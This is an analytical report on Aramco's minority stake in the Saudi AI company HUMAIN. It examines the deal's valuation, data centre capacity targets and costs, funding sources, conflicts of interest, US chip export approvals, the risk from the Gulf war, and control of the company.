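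Even an exact figure for Aramco's total contribution might not show what HUMAIN would be worth to an outside investor, because the Saudi state controls both sides of the deal. In an ordinary sale, the buyer and seller have opposing interests in the price, and either can deal with someone else. HUMAIN's owners could have started with the 51/49 split and then decided what Aramco should contribute, rather than valuing the company first. They may well have hired independent valuers, but the closing statement mentions no valuation. A sale of new shares to an investor with no ties to the Saudi state would be a better test of the price.

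## Why Aramco and PIF share HUMAIN, and the objections

PIF could have kept all of HUMAIN, and Aramco could have bought computing power without buying shares. The closing statement gives most of their reasons for sharing the company, in fairly general terms. PIF wants HUMAIN to grow faster than it would with PIF's funding alone, and wants one national AI programme instead of two. Aramco wants to earn money from technology it already has, share in HUMAIN's growth and use HUMAIN's computing power for oil and gas.

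### HUMAIN's targets and their cost

PIF's argument about money depends on HUMAIN needing a lot of it, and HUMAIN's building targets make that plausible. The published target for 2030 has risen from 1.9 gigawatts to 3. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*, still gave the lower figure on 9 September, less than eight weeks before the closing, so HUMAIN either raised its goal that autumn or began counting differently.

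Aramco's money and assets may have allowed a bigger plan. The new figure may also include joint ventures. EnterpriseAM reports that HUMAIN and Center3, a subsidiary of the Saudi telecoms company STC, plan to develop up to 1 gigawatt together, and 1.9 plus 1 is close to 3. Or the old figure may have covered only computing equipment and the new one whole sites, but cooling and other overheads would then have to add almost 60%, which is a lot for a modern data centre. PIF and Aramco gave no explanation and did not mention the goal of over 6 gigawatts by 2034, so 3 gigawatts is best treated as the current target and 1.9 as the one it replaced.

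Either number is large for Saudi Arabia. According to official data that Hancock cites, the country's data centres had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, up from 68 in 2021. Starting from almost nothing, HUMAIN would have to add about 700 megawatts a year to reach 3 gigawatts by the end of 2030, eight or nine times the rate at which the whole country has added capacity since 2021.

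Alvarez & Marsal, a professional services firm, estimates that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion in debt. The estimate covers other companies as well as HUMAIN and assumes developers will complete only about half the capacity they have announced. Aramco's $2.6 billion is about 6% of the total, but about a quarter of the $10 billion that would not be borrowed.

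Two other announcements give a rough cost for HUMAIN alone. Center3 has committed $10 billion to reach 1 gigawatt, though that figure may leave out the chips, and HUMAIN has a $10 billion deal with the chipmaker AMD for 500 megawatts. At $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, 3 gigawatts would cost $30 billion to $60 billion, and Aramco's cash would pay for only 130 to 260 megawatts.

HUMAIN could build more by borrowing. If it could borrow in the same proportion as in the Alvarez & Marsal estimate, $2.6 billion from Aramco would support about $8.4 billion of debt. Together, the two sums could pay for between 0.5 and 1.1 gigawatts of data centre capacity. This assumes that HUMAIN spends all the cash on data centres and that lenders are willing, and lenders usually want long contracts with customers first.

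HUMAIN is looking for money elsewhere too.

| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Aramco | $2.6 billion in cash | Contributions in 2026 |
| Blackstone, an American investment firm | $3 billion | Data centre deal, announced in 2025 |
| Data centre fund | $2.5 billion | HUMAIN was reportedly seeking investors in September 2026 |
| Listing in Riyadh and New York | Not announced | Planned by 2029 |

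The Blackstone figure comes from an advertisement by PIF (2025) and may be the value of the projects rather than cash for HUMAIN. Even if HUMAIN could spend all of the first three amounts, they would total just over $8 billion. Tareq Amin announced the listing plan in October 2025, on the day HUMAIN's owners signed their term sheet, according to Arab News' *Aramco agrees to take minority stake in PIF-backed AI firm Humain* (2025). By September 2026, Amin was assembling a team to prepare the listing.

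### Why PIF would not pay alone

PIF could itself have afforded Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash. PIF (2026) reported a net profit of $17 billion for 2025. The fund had invested more than $199 billion in Saudi Arabia over five years, or about $40 billion a year. Aramco's cash equals about 7% of that yearly amount.

But PIF has many other companies to fund, and much of its wealth is in holdings it cannot sell quickly. Kurt Davis Jr, an adviser at Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that PIF has been explicit that its companies "must reduce their draw on the sovereign". PIF calls the period from 2026 to 2030 the "Value Realization Phase" (Surbey, 2026, *PIF Strategy 2026 — 2030*), which also suggests more attention to returns. So PIF probably brought in Aramco by choice, to leave more money for other things.

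HUMAIN plans to launch a venture fund of at least $10 billion, nearly four times what Aramco is paying in 2026, which fits poorly with a shortage of capital. Amin says the fund will only back companies that use Saudi data centres or employ people in the country, so it could bring in customers. HUMAIN may also raise most of the money from others. Still, whatever it invests in start-ups itself would leave less for data centres.

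PIF also argues that one company avoids duplicated work. Aramco Digital was selling inference from Dammam when PIF set up HUMAIN to sell similar services, and both needed the same scarce engineers. A single company can also negotiate with chipmakers as one large customer.

The savings on machines are probably small, since Aramco's own AI computers were equivalent to only about 1% of HUMAIN's first Nvidia order. The merger of efforts is also incomplete, because Center3 still has its own plan for 1 gigawatt by 2030, even though PIF owns 62% of its parent, STC. HUMAIN and Center3 addressed that overlap with a planned joint venture, in which HUMAIN would own 51% and STC 49%. EnterpriseAM describes it as a six-month memorandum of understanding for an initial 250 megawatts, with the rest dependent on contracts.

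### What Aramco gets

In the closing statement, PIF and Aramco wrote that the partnership should improve Aramco's "monetisation of existing AI and digital assets". Aramco has wanted to sell its technology for some time. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that in early 2023, around the time Aramco launched Aramco Digital, the company began a project called the Global AI Corridor to develop and market AI products. By late 2025 Aramco had identified 442 uses for AI in its own operations and deployed more than 200 solutions. HUMAIN could offer some of these solutions to other industrial companies.

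Aramco used to keep everything its assets earned, but will now get 49% of what they earn inside HUMAIN. An asset that made $100 million a year for Aramco would have to make about $204 million for HUMAIN before Aramco's share matched the old income. The argument about existing assets therefore works by itself only if HUMAIN can earn about twice as much from them. Aramco may still come out ahead, because it also receives 49% of the rest of HUMAIN's profits.

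HUMAIN would also need large profits to meet Aramco's hopes for growth. Aramco earned a return of 19.8% on the capital it employed in 2025. To earn the same on $2.64 billion, it would need about $520 million a year from HUMAIN, which would require HUMAIN to make an annual profit of almost $1.1 billion. Including the contributed assets would raise the required profit. PIF and Aramco promised "attractive margins" but published no revenue or profit figures for HUMAIN, which is likely to have years of low profits or losses during its huge building programme.

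Aramco's need for computing in its operations is a weaker reason to own shares, because any customer can rent computing. Ownership might give Aramco priority when chips are scarce, or more say over where its oil field data is stored. Both are plausible, but the owners have not publicly given either as a reason.

Aramco may also hope to sell more energy. In October 2025 its chief executive, Amin Nasser, spoke of opportunities from AI's energy demand. But HUMAIN would make little difference to fuel sales. To supply 3 gigawatts around the clock, gas plants with an efficiency of 50% would burn the equivalent of about 85,000 barrels of oil a day, less than 1% of Aramco's production. HUMAIN also intends to rely partly on solar power.

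Independent analysis of the completed deal is scarce. Al-Eqtisadiah, a Saudi newspaper, published the most substantial commentary on the day of the closing, and it was favourable. It argued that Aramco's industrial experience could help HUMAIN with one of the hardest problems in the business, moving from building data centres and models to selling services that make money. That is a fair point about Aramco's skills, but it would be stronger with evidence that Aramco had already sold much of this technology to outsiders, since savings at its own plants don't show that others will pay for it.

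### Aramco as owner and customer

Aramco is now both a customer of HUMAIN, which gives it a reason to want low prices, and an owner, which means it benefits from high ones. This objection is an inference from the deal's structure, not a named analyst's criticism.

Suppose Aramco pays HUMAIN $1 million more than the market price for computing. HUMAIN's profit rises by $1 million, ignoring tax, and Aramco's share of that is $490,000. PIF gains the other $510,000 at Aramco's expense. If Aramco underpays by $1 million, PIF loses $510,000. Aramco therefore benefits from a low price, but its managers might accept a high one if the government wanted HUMAIN to look successful.

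Companies often buy from businesses they partly own, and they can manage the conflict of interest with independent directors, competing bids and prices based on similar contracts. Accounting rules generally require some disclosure of such dealings. PIF and Aramco have not published what safeguards they use. These safeguards will matter more when HUMAIN lists, because new investors will want to know how much of its revenue comes from a shareholder.

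### Is Aramco's money outside capital?

The Saudi state controls both Aramco and PIF. Private investors hold 2.48% of Aramco, so their share of the $2.6 billion is only about $65 million. For the state, the deal mostly moves money from an oil company to an AI company. Any cash Aramco gives HUMAIN is cash it cannot pay out as dividends, most of which go to the government.

Bloomberg's *Middle East’s AI Champions Are Drawing Firepower From Oil Giants* (2025) describes a similar pattern in Abu Dhabi, where the state oil company has increased its work with the national AI champion. The Gulf states are using oil revenue to meet AI companies' growing need for capital.

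The deal still helps PIF, which has its own budget and debts. Aramco brings technical staff and a large potential customer, which PIF could not have supplied by putting in more money. Lenders may also be more comfortable with two strong owners than with one. But the deal doesn't give HUMAIN an independent judgement that it is worth the money. Davis argued that a listing would provide "permanent capital, audited disclosure" and cheaper debt, but pointed out that by 2029 HUMAIN would still have most of its spending ahead of it. Davis was speaking about the listing in September, not about Aramco's purchase.

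### The risk to Aramco's public shareholders

Aramco's public shareholders indirectly own about 1.2% of HUMAIN, so they would bear about $12 million of a $1 billion loss at the company. They also bear a share of any overpayment for computing. No analyst appears to have raised this objection either, but it follows from the ownership figures.

Aramco's cash for HUMAIN is small for now. In 2026 it equals about 12% of one quarter's base dividend, which was $21.89 billion according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco's Resilience Pays Off as Profit Rises to $31.2 Bn* (2026). Public shareholders could also gain if HUMAIN does well.

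Later payments are a bigger concern. If 3 gigawatts cost $30 billion to $60 billion and the owners had to supply a little under a quarter of that, as in the Alvarez & Marsal estimate, Aramco's 49% share would be $3.5 billion to $7 billion. Aramco could afford that too, but public shareholders have almost no power to stop the spending because the government directly holds over 81% of the shares. Their protection depends on whether Aramco's board judges HUMAIN as an investment or as a national project.

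### American chips

More Saudi funding would not let HUMAIN import chips that the US government refuses to approve for export. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved exports of tens of thousands of Nvidia chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (Kahn, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*). EnterpriseAM reports that HUMAIN's approval covered thousands of GB300s. Neither account gives the conditions of the approvals. Such licences commonly limit who can use the chips and require security measures and regular reports, so the conditions could affect which customers HUMAIN can serve.

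The approval came in the same week that HUMAIN announced a plan with Nvidia and Amazon for 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh. HUMAIN also agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre for Elon Musk's xAI, also using Nvidia chips. An approval for tens of thousands of chips would not cover both projects, so HUMAIN needs more licences. Its deals with AMD and Qualcomm make it less dependent on Nvidia, but it still depends on US approval because both companies are American.

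In September 2026, Saudi Arabia still lacked the A:5 export designation that the US had recently given the UAE. Hancock reports that this status lets G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027, unless it changes its structure. G42 had held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that HUMAIN was also seeking outside investors to prepare for a "G42-style arrangement with Washington".

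Aramco is the wrong kind of investor for that purpose and may even make American officials more cautious. Kahn reports that some national security experts worry about Saudi Arabia's defence technology agreements with China, and that Aramco has spoken openly about using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One of Aramco's venture funds also joined a funding round of about $400 million for Zhipu AI in 2024. Still, the prospect of Aramco as an owner did not prevent the Commerce Department from approving the chips three weeks after PIF and Aramco announced their term sheet.

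### War in the Gulf

In early March 2026, during the war between the US and Iran, drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon, HUMAIN's partner in Riyadh, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. Amazon moved customers' work to other regions and expected a "prolonged" recovery. Hancock writes that these were the first military attacks to directly target and disrupt a major American technology company's data centres.

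Khan (2026), in *Aramco posts 34 per cent jump in third-quarter profit*, reports drone and missile attacks on Aramco by Yemen's Houthi rebels, and an attack on a refinery south of Riyadh. HUMAIN said in September that the war had not delayed its plans.

HUMAIN's main attraction is price. Kahn reports that Saudi Arabia expects to run AI services for 30% less than in the US. Customers will have to weigh that saving against the risk of an attack, and may spend some of it on backup capacity elsewhere. If the risk also leads them to sign fewer long contracts, HUMAIN would find it harder to borrow.

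Aramco's stake may offer HUMAIN some financial protection, though it does not make HUMAIN's buildings safer. Higher oil prices and refining margins helped raise Aramco's adjusted net income by 9% in the third quarter of 2026, despite the disruption. A war that hurts HUMAIN could therefore leave one of its owners with more cash to support it. This protection would fail if attacks stopped Aramco from exporting oil.

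### Who controls HUMAIN

PIF owns the majority of HUMAIN, but a serious dispute between the owners is hard to imagine. The crown prince chairs both HUMAIN and PIF, and as prime minister he leads the government that owns most of Aramco. PIF's governor also chairs Aramco. Aramco's managers may well argue with PIF over prices or spending, but the same few people can settle the argument regardless of shareholdings.

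As majority owner, PIF would normally include all of HUMAIN's debt in its own accounts, while Aramco would not. If HUMAIN borrows heavily, PIF's reported debts would therefore grow, even though Aramco shares the cost.

The listing could end PIF's majority. If HUMAIN sold new shares amounting to just 2% of the enlarged company, PIF would fall below 50% unless it bought some itself. With 10% in new shares, PIF would have 45.9% and Aramco 44.1%. The state would still control HUMAIN through PIF and Aramco together, but PIF would need the support of Aramco or other investors to win a vote. Aramco could avoid this by selling some of its own shares instead, but the money would then go to Aramco rather than to HUMAIN's data centres.

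An American majority stake like the one G42 has discussed would be a much larger change. If American investors bought new shares amounting to 51% of HUMAIN, PIF would hold about 25% and Aramco about 24%. PIF and Aramco would have to give up control of the national AI company to secure its supply of chips.
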